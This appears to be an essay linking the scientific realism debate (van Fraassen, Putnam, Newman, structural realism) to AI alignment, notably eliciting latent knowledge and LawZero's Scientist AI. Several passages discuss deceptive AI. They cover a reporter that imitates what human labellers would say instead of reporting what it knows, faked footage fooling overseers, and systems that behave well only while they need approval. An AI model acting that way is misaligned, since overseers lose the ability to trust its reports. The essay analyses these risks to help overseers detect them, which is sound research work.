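Telling the water plant's overseers the cause of an illness helps them only if they have reason to believe it. Suppose a reporter has blamed parasites for years and, working from that theory, has correctly forecast every outbreak in the region. A realist would take this record as evidence that the parasites exist. Van Fraassen would say it gives us reason to believe only the theory's claims about observable things, such as who falls ill. If the realist is right, developers who reward good predictions may get truth about hidden things as a by-product.

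### Miracles and survivors

The best-known argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If a theory is true, or nearly so, we should expect its predictions to be right. If electrons didn't exist, it would be an astonishing coincidence that theories about them worked so well.

Van Fraassen answered with an analogy to evolution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Theories compete, and scientists drop the ones whose predictions fail, so the theories still in use have predicted well. These theories have "latched on to actual regularities in nature", but those regularities may all be observable, and a theory can capture them while being wrong about everything else.

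The philosopher Jarrett Leplin replied with a comparison to tennis. Tough qualifying rounds explain why all the Wimbledon finalists are great players, but not why any particular finalist is great, which depends on facts about that player. Similarly, selection may explain why scientists use successful theories without explaining why any one of those theories succeeds.

Selection alone doesn't explain continued success either. If 1,024 people each forecast ten yes-or-no events by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right. Dropping everyone who makes a mistake fully explains the survivor's record, but she still has only an even chance of getting the eleventh right. Good scientific theories do much better than that on new tests. Van Fraassen can say that these theories describe real regularities, which the coin-tossers' guesses don't. A realist will then ask why the regularities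 hold, and van Fraassen denies that there must be an answer.

Putnam's argument also doesn't account for how rare true theories might be. Suppose 90 per cent of true theories succeed, 10 per cent of false ones do, and one proposed theory in a hundred is true. Out of 1,000 proposals, 9 true theories and 99 false ones will succeed, so a successful theory has only about an 8 per cent chance of being true.

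Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann responded in 2018 that the success rate of a whole field is evidence about how many of its theories are true. Suppose that true theories succeed 90 per cent of the time and false ones 10 per cent of the time. If half the theories in a field succeed, then half must be true, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a successful theory in that field has a 90 per cent chance of being true. But this assumes that false theories seldom succeed. If scientists keep revising false theories until half of them fit, a field in which half the theories succeed might contain no true ones. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, concludes that the argument's force varies between disciplines and depends on how stable their theories are.

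### The best of a bad lot

Putnam's argument uses inference to the best explanation, the rule of believing the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Engineers follow something like this rule when they infer from cloudy water that a filter is cracked. If the rule is also sound for unobservable things, it supports realism directly.

Van Fraassen points out that scientists' behaviour would look the same if they believed only that their best explanations were empirically adequate. He doesn't recommend believing even that much just because a theory is the best explanation. He adds that a realist must say why "the theory is true" explains more than "the theory is empirically adequate". A realist can fairly answer that saying people fall ill just as they would if there were parasites mostly restates what needed explaining. But this shows only that the parasite theory would be a better explanation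 if it were true, and van Fraassen questions whether that is a reason to believe it.

Van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection is that people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, which may all be false. Suppose the overseers consider parasites, a chemical and a bacterial toxin, and conclude that parasites would be 80 per cent likely if one of the three were responsible. The true cause could also be something nobody has considered, such as a virus. If there is an even chance that the true cause is on their list, they should give parasites a probability of 40 per cent.

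Realists reply that scientists don't draw up their lists at random. Biologists already know a lot about what spreads through water, which makes it more likely that the right answer is among their candidates. Van Fraassen can ask how they learned this, if not by earlier inferences of the same kind. Realists also reply that the objection threatens his own view. If every theory on the list is false, every one may also be wrong about next year's observations, yet on his view accepting a theory involves believing that it is right about them. Van Fraassen can accept this consequence, because he never claimed that the evidence compels anyone to hold that belief.

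More simply, the overseers can reserve some probability for "none of these". The reporter should do the same, and a reward that forces it to choose from a fixed list would hide its uncertainty.

### Extra credit for explaining well

Van Fraassen's next objection concerns people who express their beliefs as probabilities and update them by Bayes's rule, which already determines how far evidence should change each probability. If someone then raises a hypothesis's probability further because it explains the evidence best, she becomes incoherent, meaning that a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that she considers fair but that lose her money whatever happens.

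Suppose an overseer gives parasites and a chemical a probability of 0.5 each. She is about to learn whether tea drinkers, who boil their water, have mostly stayed well. She thinks the chance of this is 0.8 if the cause is parasites and 0.4 if it is a chemical, so 0.6 overall. By Bayes's rule, if the tea drinkers did stay well, her probability for parasites should rise to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. But she plans to raise it to 0.8, because parasites would explain the finding so neatly. A bookmaker who knows her plan can make three trades with her:

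1. Before the news, he buys from her, for 20, a ticket that pays 30 if the cause is parasites. They agree to cancel the sale if the tea drinkers did not stay well. At a probability of two thirds, the price is fair.
2. He also sells her, for 2.40, a ticket that pays 4 if the tea drinkers stayed well. At a probability of 0.6, this is fair too.
3. If they did stay well, he sells her a ticket just like the one he bought, for 24, which is fair at her new probability of 0.8.

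If the tea drinkers stayed well, the two parasite tickets cancel out, leaving her down 4. She gained 1.60 on the other ticket, so her total loss is 2.40. If they didn't, she has lost the 2.40 she paid for the second ticket, so her loss is the same either way.

Realists can avoid this by including explanatory power in the starting probabilities. If the overseer thinks from the start that parasites are the better kind of explanation, she can give them a probability of two thirds before hearing about the tea drinkers. The news then doubles the odds from 2:1 to 4:1, and she reaches 0.8 by Bayes's rule alone. Some defenders of the bonus also reply that refusing bad bets is different from having accurate beliefs. The first reply seems logically better to me, but the realist still has to say why a good explanation deserves a higher starting probability.

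### Simplicity

Simplicity could give a theory that head start. Van Fraassen denies that simplicity is a sign of truth. He calls it a practical virtue, since simple theories are easier to use and extend, and thinks it "surely absurd" to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds some evidence that people overrate simplicity. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people chose whether one disease or a pair of diseases explained a patient's symptoms. Most preferred the pair only when they were told it was ten times more common than the single disease. In physics, the elegant Kaluza-Klein theory failed, while the less elegant Standard Model of particle physics has succeeded.

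One realist answer is that simple hypotheses often make more definite predictions. If a crack in the eastern filter is to blame, people in the east of the town should fall ill. If the hypothesis is only that contamination got in somewhere, the illness could appear in any of ten districts, with a probability of 0.1 each. Illness in the east then favours the crack by ten to one. This support is legitimate, but it comes from predicting something observable, so it can't help us choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations.

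Another answer is that everyone has to rely on simplicity, even to forecast what people will see. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of gauge readings, and they give different values for tomorrow's reading. Anyone who expects a steady trend to continue prefers a simple curve to the others. This doesn't prove that simple theories are true about hidden things, but it makes it harder to justify distrusting simplicity there while relying on it everywhere else.

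### A tempting argument from history

The pessimistic induction is the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises van Fraassen's followers not to use it, even though it seems to support his position. If its conclusion is that believing current theories is irrational, it conflicts with his permissive view of rationality, as the argument from underdetermination does. It also relies on induction, and he has written that he doesn't think induction exists "in any form".

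Past theories have also been wrong about observable things. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, was slightly wrong about the orbit of Mercury. If past failures make it unreasonable to believe that current theories are true, they cast similar doubt on the belief that those theories are empirically adequate.

### Training as a jungle

Van Fraassen's account of selection fits the training of a neural network even better than it fits science. Gradient descent reduces the network's prediction errors, and developers keep the versions that predict best. The procedure never compares the network's inner workings with the hidden causes of the data.

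Some founders of machine learning were content with successful prediction. According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Vladimir Vapnik, who helped create the influential support vector machine method, tied the field to instrumentalism. He thought the important goal was to predict well on new cases, and that what a model reveals about the world was not central. The statistician Leo Breiman took a similar view. Ratti's example is cancer genomics, where biologists can use an opaque model to sort tumours into types and check the results against clinical and laboratory measures, even though the model doesn't give them an explanation of how the cancer works.

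Vapnik's view concerns what developers should aim for, and it leaves open what they get. A network trained only to predict might still come to represent hidden causes, because doing so helps it to predict. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, defend a version of this idea by adapting the miracle argument to AI. In outline:

1. If an AI system captures what it makes predictions about, it is likely to succeed.
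2. If it doesn't capture it, it is unlikely to succeed.
3. So an AI system that succeeds has probably captured it.

Each step of the argument takes into account how often comparable AI systems succeed, as Dawid and Hartmann did for theories. In earlier work, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel concluded that the system contains representations. They now argue instead for "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were also about something. One of their examples is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather. They claim only that the argument is as good as the traditional one, and say antirealists can accept its conclusion.

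Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep learning systems often understand their subject in the sense of having an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. But he thinks they usually fall short of scientific understanding, partly because they do little to unify different phenomena. Van Fraassen could accept most of this, since he also says that successful theories track regularities.

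### Success at a second hospital

The second premise of the AI argument is the doubtful one. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) question it in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* by distinguishing prediction from accommodation. A theory accommodates a fact if scientists built the theory to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if they didn't. Accommodating a fact is no miracle, because the way scientists built the theory explains the fit.

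Researchers trained a network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue images from one Dutch hospital. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher score than a healthy one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was 98 per cent on new slides from the same hospital and 94 per cent on slides from a second hospital, which stained its tissue differently.

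Pizzochero and Ratti count even the success on new slides from the first hospital as accommodation. Those slides had the same patterns as the training images, including patterns due to the hospital's own methods, such as staining, so a network that relied on the staining could have done just as well. The second hospital's slides shared only some of the patterns, so success there is better evidence that the network had picked up something about cancer.

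They also measured the distance from each image from the second hospital to the nearest training images, as the network encoded them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong, so it did best on images that resembled its training images. They found that most of the correct answers from a much larger model, which fills in missing parts of proteins, were also for proteins close to a sample of its training data.

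They conclude that the AI argument faces a dilemma. If success means pure prediction, AI systems never achieve it. If success includes cases like the second hospital, training largely explains it, so there is no miracle left to explain.

Leplin's point about tennis players weakens the second half of this argument. Training explains how the developers came to have a network that works at the second hospital, but an explanation of why it works there has to mention something the network picked up that both hospitals' slides share. Pizzochero and Ratti accept much of this when they treat success under changed conditions as evidence that a model has captured the patterns that matter, but they stay neutral on whether such patterns reveal causes. In their experiment, the shared pattern could be just how cancerous tissue looks on a slide.

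### Hidden parts of the network

A similar dispute arises about what happens inside a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the steps of its computation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the features these researchers look for to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could explain what they saw. In an argument resembling Putnam's, they claim that networks do well on new data to the extent that they have learned structure in the data that comes from the world, and that this structure gives researchers something real to find.

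Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for an explanation of a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly by looking up the answers in a memorised table. The explanation "It adds the units, then carries to the tens" would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

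The two standards are a little like empirical adequacy and truth, but interpretability researchers have an advantage over physicists. They can read and change any number inside the network, so they can test an explanation's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks will turn out to have memorised answers or to rely on faulty rules of thumb, so success at a task doesn't establish which kind of explanation is right.

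### A model that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict like Johannes Kepler had also found the hidden cause that Isaac Newton proposed. Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also accounts for much else.

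They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a little more training on new tasks that would be easy for a system that used Newton's theory. In one, they gave it the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points on orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program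 found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

Missing information may explain part of the failure. A small planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly changes its path around a much heavier sun, so two planets of different mass could leave nearly the same record of positions under different forces. The comparison model received the masses, whereas the transformer had to infer them. But the missing masses don't explain the formulas without distance, because the distance can be calculated from the positions.

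The experiment shows that a network can predict one kind of observation almost perfectly without using the underlying law. It doesn't rule out that networks can find such laws. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Lemos and others in which a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, after the researchers had built his laws of motion into its design. A realist can also say that the transformer's success was too narrow for the miracle argument to apply. The transformer failed when its task changed, whereas Newton's theory worked for tides and comets as well as planets.

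Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, where the hidden state is the board. They trained networks on lists of moves alone. The next moves the networks ranked highest were legal about 90 per cent of the time. But when a network was trained further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal moves exactly right. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

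This matters for the SmartVault, where Christiano and colleagues hoped to translate what the predictor had learned about the diamond. If a thief's faked footage will always look the same as footage of the real diamond, a predictor trained only on footage can predict just as well without distinguishing the two situations. Even a perfectly accurate translation of what it had learned might then not show whether the diamond was there. If the fake could later fail, for instance if the tape peeled off the lens, the two situations would lead to different forecasts, so distinguishing them would improve the predictions.

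### The honest fund and the Ponzi scheme

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, the fund has so far paid 20 per cent a year to everyone who withdrew their money. Its spokesman says that people have observed the manager's honesty, while talk of a scheme is speculation about things nobody has seen.

His opponent, the Epistemologist, replies that "honest" and "scheming" are two possible values of a latent variable, a quantity that people infer as a cause of the data but that isn't in the data itself. Neither value has been observed any more than the other. The past payments fit both, because a schemer would also repay early investors to attract more money.

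To choose between them, the Epistemologist considers more than the payments. Earning a reliable 20 per cent a year is extremely hard, and pretending to do so is a familiar fraud. Suppose that, among managers with records like this one, nine are schemers for every one who is honest. This manager is then 90 per cent likely to be a schemer. If a scheme has an even chance of collapsing within two years, new investors face a 45 per cent risk of not being paid, despite the manager's perfect record.

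The Epistemologist accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes right. Physicists who have measured the electron's mass for a century should expect the same value next year, because they know of nothing else that bears on the question. With the fund, people do know other relevant things, which the spokesman wants them to ignore.

None of this refutes van Fraassen, because the dialogue criticizes extrapolation from past observations, which he doesn't defend. A constructive empiricist could predict the fund's collapse from the theory that the manager is scheming, and keep her money out of the fund, without believing anything about his private motives.

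Yudkowsky's characters then apply the lesson to AI. Early systems might behave well because they are too simple to do anything else, and later ones because they know what people want to see. A record of good behaviour would fit both explanations and would not show how a more capable system would act once it no longer needed people's approval. One reader who reviewed the essay found nobody who argued as crudely as the spokesman does, though another thought people had been making the argument. Either way, overseers need a test on which an honest system and a scheming one would probably behave differently, such as an audit for hidden goals.

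## What ties a claim about hidden things to the right things

Suppose the reporter's record of correct forecasts convinces the water plant's overseers that there are parasites in the water. They are still assuming that the reporter's word "parasites" refers to parasites rather than something else that accompanies the same illnesses. The realist's target depends on this assumption, because a report can be right about hidden things only if its words refer to particular hidden things. Observation alone doesn't justify the assumption, as philosophers discovered while arguing about a compromise between realism and its critics.

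### Believing only the structure

Structural realism is the view that we should believe what successful theories imply about how hidden things are related, and suspend judgement about what those things are like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), John Worrall introduced it into the current debate in 1989, hoping to respect both the miracle argument and the history of abandoned theories. Augustin Fresnel explained light by an elastic solid called the ether, which physicists no longer believe in. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field replaced Fresnel's theory but kept much of its mathematical form. Chemists who thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston were wrong about the substance, but right that burning and breathing are the same kind of process and that smelting ore reverses it.

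This suggests a target for reports that lies between van Fraassen's and the realist's. The reporter would have to be right about everything observable and about the pattern of relations among hidden things, but not about what the hidden things are.

To state a theory's structure exactly, structural realists often use a device that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929. Write the theory as Θ(O, T), where O stands for its observational terms and T for its theoretical ones. Its Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term with a variable and says that something fits:

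There exist X such that Θ(O, X)

Take a small theory with two theoretical predicates, "parasite" and "alive":

- Every cloudy glass of water contains something that is a parasite and is alive.
- Everyone who drinks from a glass containing such a thing falls ill.

Its Ramsey sentence is "There are two properties, X and Y, such that every cloudy glass contains something with both, and everyone who drinks from a glass containing something with both falls ill." This still implies that everyone who drinks from a cloudy glass falls ill and that the cloudy glasses contain something, but it no longer specifies what they contain.

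### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. The mathematician Max Newman found the weakness in this idea long before Worrall revived it. Two sets of things have the same structure if they are isomorphic, the kind of match that van Fraassen's exact definition of adequacy requires. For example, a map with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group it represents.

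Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that any collection can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members. For example, a hundred grains of silt can have the structure of the friendships in a village of a hundred people. Each grain is paired with a different villager, and two grains count as related if their villagers are friends. So if we learn only that some relation or other gives a collection this structure, we learn little more than how many members it has.

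The same trick makes the Ramsey sentence true when the theory is false. Suppose four glasses contain no parasites, but each has one grain of silt too small to see. Call the grains in glasses 1 to 4 a, b, c and d respectively. Glasses 1 and 2 are cloudy, and their drinkers fell ill because of a dissolved chemical. Glasses 3 and 4 are clear, and their drinkers stayed well. If any collection of things counts as a property, let X be the collection of a and b, and Y the collection of a, b and c. Only a and b have both properties. Every cloudy glass contains one of them, and everyone who drank from a glass containing one fell ill, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

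The sentence has content, because no choice of X and Y would make it true if the person who drank from glass 2 had stayed well. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists as a common confusion the idea that Newman showed that a Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are. A Ramsey sentence also includes the theory's claims about observable things.

In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, Ketland used van Fraassen's definition of adequacy to show that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that makes it empirically adequate and that contains as many hidden things as the world does.

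The proof uses Newman's pairing. Given such a model, we match its observable things with the real ones and pair its hidden things with the world's hidden things in any way we like. We then count real things as related whenever their counterparts in the model are. The world's hidden things therefore stand in relations that satisfy the theory.

Ketland also corrected a claim by William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman, who revived Newman's objection in 1985. They thought the Ramsey sentence would follow if the theory was consistent, all its observational consequences were true, and the world had the right number of things. Ketland used an example from arithmetic to show that this isn't quite enough. A theory can imply that 0 lacks a certain property, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number, while also implying that some number has it. All its purely arithmetical theorems may be true, but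 every model of it must contain something besides the ordinary numbers, so none matches the actual number system. The correction makes little difference to structural realists, whose extra commitment still amounts to a claim about how many hidden things there are.

A structural target for reports would therefore be hardly stronger than van Fraassen's. The plant manager choosing between a boil notice and a shutdown would learn from a report that met it that the water contains something that fits the right pattern of relations, which is true whether the cause is a parasite or a chemical.

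### Restricting the relations

Newman anticipated the reply that the collection of grains a and b is only a list, not a real property. Suppose there are four events named a, α, β and γ, and we need a relation that links a to each of the others and links no other pair. A list of the three pairs wouldn't answer the objection, but the relation "named by letters of different alphabets" links exactly those pairs and is more than a list. A defender would have to say that this relation is too trivial to count, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they link. He concluded that we must know at least one relation among unperceived events directly, such as being next to each other in a causal process. Russell could then no longer say that we know only structure.

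Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested in 2006 that some terms, such as "alive", should keep their meanings because they apply both to observable things like fish and to unobservable things like microbes. If "alive" stays in the Ramsey sentence, grains of silt no longer make the sentence true. Demopoulos answered in 2011 that the sentence's content would still be only the theory's observational content plus a claim about how many things there are. His answer seems too strong for this example, because the sentence is now true only if each cloudy glass contains something alive. But a harmless alga in each cloudy glass would make it true just as a parasite would, so Melia and Saatsi's suggestion secures only part of what the overseers need to know.

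Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman never shows structural claims to be uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for. Raatikainen raises a separate problem in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*. Replacing a theory with its Ramsey sentence may destroy inductive links between theory and observation, even though the deductive ones survive. For example, finding live parasites in three cloudy glasses gives us reason to expect them in a fourth, but we can't infer anything similar from finding that three grains belong to some collection or other.

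### Putnam's argument

The obvious remedy is to put the word "parasite" back. Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, which he presented in 1976, suggests that this wouldn't help, because nothing we observe determines what the word refers to. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, quotes it at length. In outline:

1. Take an ideal theory. It is consistent, fits every observation, and is as simple and plausible as anyone could wish. It says that there are infinitely many things, and there are.
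2. By a theorem of logic, the theory has a model with exactly as many things as the world.
3. Pair the things in the model one to one with the things in the world.
4. Let each word of the theory refer to whatever in the world is paired with its referents in the model.
5. On this interpretation, the theory is true.

Putnam asks what it could then mean to say that the ideal theory might still be false. His argument resembles Newman's, except that Putnam keeps the theory's words and the pairing supplies their referents.

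A realist may protest that "water" refers to water, whatever the pairing. Van Fraassen shows that, to answer this, the argument has to assume that the only requirement on the word "water" is that it agree with every observation report in which somebody classifies a sample. People will make only finitely many such reports, so in an infinite world there are infinitely many things that an interpreter is free to count as water or not.

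David Lewis replied that the world itself narrows the choice of interpretation. Some classes are natural, meaning that their members really resemble one another, and others are arbitrary. Parasites of one species share an anatomy and a way of living, while most collections of microscopic specks have no such features in common. If words refer to natural classes where they can, an ideal theory may be false, because the only interpretations that make it true may assign its words to arbitrary classes.

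Lewis also needed this restriction for his own account of science. He had proposed reading a theory as the claim that exactly one set of properties fits its Ramsey sentence, so that he could define the theory's new terms as names for those properties. With no limit on what counts as a property, many sets of properties can satisfy a consistent theory with an infinite model, so the uniqueness claim fails.

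Van Fraassen doesn't want to believe in natural classes, and he thinks that nobody has to. His response begins with Putnam's instruction to pick a pairing. A pairing may exist without anyone being able to pick it out. On a perfectly uniform sphere, many points could serve as the north pole, but nobody can choose one without some way to tell it from the others. The same goes for pairing words with things in the world:

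- If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't identify any particular pairing.
- If we can describe them, we can also tell right pairings from wrong ones. An interpretation of English is wrong unless it assigns cats to the word "cat".

This seems to remove the paradox for speakers of a language, since they can't seriously wonder whether their own word "cat" refers to cats while using it. It doesn't explain how the word came to refer to cats, which van Fraassen considers a question for empirical science. He also grants that Putnam's argument applies to a language we don't know. Anthropologists who had only recordings of such a language could never settle on a unique translation.

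### Honest answers from a wrong dictionary

Developers who want to know what a neural network has computed are in much the same position as the anthropologists. They speak English but have no translation for the network's internal numbers. Van Fraassen would say that "diamond" means diamond when they say it, but that doesn't identify which pattern of numbers, if any, stands for the diamond.

A reporter that translates the predictor's model, as the SmartVault's direct translator did, works like a dictionary that assigns each English sentence a condition on the network's nodes. It answers "yes" when the condition holds and "no" when it doesn't, so it is honest in that it never misreports what it finds. But training selects the dictionary by how well its answers match the teacher's labels. In Putnam's terms, training searches for an interpretation of the network that makes the teacher's labels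 true, and many interpretations do this.

Suppose, for example, that the network has ten nodes, each either on or off, which gives 1,024 possible states. The training cases cover 100 of them. A dictionary that gives the right answer for those 100 can freely assign "yes" or "no" to each of the other 924, so 2⁹²⁴ dictionaries, more than 10²⁷⁸, fit all the labels.

Most of these dictionaries are gibberish, and a preference for simple ones would eliminate them, but the dangerous ones are fairly simple. Suppose node A is on when the diamond is on the pedestal, and node B is on when the camera shows a flawless fake. One dictionary translates "the diamond is safe" as "A is on", and another as "A or B is on". If no training case contains a flawless fake, the two dictionaries give the same answer in every case. If a case does contain one and the teacher mistakenly labels it "yes", the second dictionary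 fits the labels better.

More labels would rule out many wrong dictionaries, since accidental correlations tend to break down as the cases become more varied. But a reporter could construct its dictionary as it went along. It would predict the teacher's answer, as the human simulator does, and then look for a reading of the network that made that answer true. Logicians have general methods for constructing a model of any consistent set of sentences, so this isn't far-fetched. Every answer would be true on some interpretation, and the overseers would be no better off than with the human simulator. Truth on some interpretation is too easy to be worth rewarding, so the developers need answers that are true on the intended interpretation.

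### A model with no node for the diamond

The intended interpretation can be hard to find for another reason. Christiano and colleagues considered giving people better training labels by improving their model of the world, and one of the methods they discussed was imitative generalization. In outline:

1. Consider all the changes that people could make to their own Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what a person, with AI assistance, would forecast after making any given change.
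3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts.
4. Have people use the improved net to operate the vault and label what happened.

The third step might use gradient descent, so it might find facts that ordinary science would need too much computation to discover. The hope was that people would learn about transistors, for example, while keeping their nodes for "diamond" and "robber".

The search selects only for good forecasts, however, and the net with the best forecasts might contain none of the familiar nodes. People who adopted it could predict the footage extremely well but not know how to label anything except the footage. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching such a model with human concepts ontology identification. The predictor might describe a room entirely in terms of atoms, or forecast public events from principles about how ideas spread, without reference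 to what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the predictor's categories as categories at all.

This problem affects van Fraassen's target as well as the realist's. His definition of empirical adequacy assumes that we know which parts of a model represent observable things. A diamond is observable, but if overseers can't find the part of the predictor's model that represents it, they can't use that model to find out whether the pedestal is empty.

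Christiano and colleagues have some hope of solving the problem. They compare it to being handed the source code of a simulation in which we live, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in it might take only a few, because we could run it and watch, and the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. They admit that this is an intuition, and they want an account of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model. In 2021, they couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent.

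### Simple dictionaries

The training counterpart of Lewis's reply to Putnam is to penalise complicated dictionaries, which would favour "A is on" over "A or B is on". This assumes that the right translation is simpler than its rivals. But as the SmartVault case showed, translating from a huge network may be more complicated than imitating a person.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising computation. The predictor has already computed what happened in the vault, so a direct translator may only need to look up the answer, while a human simulator has to infer it from the footage. But in a network with 10¹³ nodes, even looking up the answer could take more computation than imitating a person. They left this approach open because sufficiently hard training cases might still give the translator an advantage.

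Another of their proposals is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator that checks whether the 38th node equals the 187th will produce nonsense when connected to a different network, whereas a human simulator works with almost any network because it needs only the predicted footage. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and answering nonsense whenever it is connected to another. This description can be short if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model with a vast number of atoms and a few physical laws would be.

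Simplicity also differs from Lewis's naturalness. His natural classes are features of the world, while a penalty during training measures how simply a class can be expressed in terms of the network's nodes. If the network has a single node for "anyone watching would be satisfied" but spreads the diamond over a million nodes for atoms, the penalty will wrongly favour the first.

The words people care about do not always name natural classes. "Jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which nobody could tell apart in the eighteenth century. Suppose a process has turned the jadeite in a vault into nephrite, and an overseer from that time asks whether the jade is still there. "Yes" is correct as she uses the word. If a dictionary restricted "jade" to jadeite, the more natural class, the answer would be "no", and she would think someone had stolen it. The most useful answer would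 be "yes", with a warning that the jade has changed in a way she has no word for.

### Studying the parts and their history

A different remedy is to look inside the network instead of choosing among dictionaries by their answers. Interpretability researchers could work out what groups of nodes do, and developers could train the reporter to give the same interpretations, starting with small groups and moving on to larger ones. This training would favor a reporter that follows the network's structure, because the labels would describe the network as well as the vault.

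This assumes that the researchers can read the parts correctly and that their methods still work on parts they have never examined. If they make a systematic mistake, the reporter will learn it. Internal structure alone is also not enough, for the reason Newman gave. With the labels removed, a simple diagram of the solar system could pass for an old-fashioned diagram of an atom. But researchers also know which inputs come from which camera, information that Russell's structure lacked. They can put a diamond in front of the lens, take it away, and see which nodes respond. This ties nodes to the world in cases they can stage, but it can't distinguish a node for diamonds from one for convincing images of diamonds until they stage a case where only one of the two is present.

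A node's history could supply some of the missing evidence. On causal theories of reference, a word refers to something partly because of how people introduced it. "Neptune" refers to Neptune because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and others learned it from them. Researchers could similarly watch a network during training, note when a group of nodes first responds to diamonds, and follow that group as the network grows. Interpreting a small network early and updating the interpretation may be easier than starting with a large, finished network.

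The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for realists who used causal theories to explain what abandoned terms referred to. If "ether" referred to whatever caused the phenomena that led people to introduce the word, then it referred to the electromagnetic field, and Fresnel was talking about fields. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1984 that this approach makes successful reference trivial, since almost any phenomenon has some cause. The approach also separates what people are talking about from what they think they are talking about. By the same reasoning, Aristotle was referring to motion through curved spacetime when he discussed how objects naturally fall.

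A node's history is ambiguous in a similar way. Diamonds, the light they reflect and the images on the sensor all helped form the node, so its origin doesn't settle which of them it now represents. Later training could also turn a node that tracked diamonds into one that tracks what viewers will believe about diamonds, perhaps in a single large reorganisation that researchers fail to follow. Researchers would have to keep testing the node on staged thefts, and the tests would cover only the kinds of theft that someone knew how to stage. Starting with variables that already have names in ordinary language would avoid much of the translation, but researchers would still need evidence that each variable tracked what its name described.

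## Training an AI to judge claims that were never observed

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI whose variables have ordinary-language names from the start. Its design, called Scientist AI, aims for the realist's target. The AI should give a probability for any clear statement about the world, whether or not anyone has observed what the statement describes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) first proposed the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the theory in detail. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that LawZero still had to build the system.

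Scientist AI's predictor takes a statement in English and returns a probability that it is true. Unlike the SmartVault, Scientist AI has no separate reporter to translate what the predictor has learned. Overseers can ask about parasites by using the word "parasites", so the design depends on that word keeping its ordinary meaning inside the system.

### Sorting the data

Before training, developers put every record into one of two forms, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. A factual observation gives a measured value, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular person or organisation said something, with the source and date. At the water plant, the two forms might look like this:

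- The meter at the eastern filter showed 4 at noon on 3 May.
- The plant manager wrote on 3 May, "There are no parasites in the water."

The second record is true even if the manager was wrong. Anything that isn't a measurement, a computation or a proof becomes a communication act by default, including greetings and expressions of taste.

This helps with the labelling mistakes that favoured the human simulator in the SmartVault. A mistaken label would enter the data as "the labeller answered yes", which is true, and the AI could explain that answer by supposing that something had fooled the labeller.

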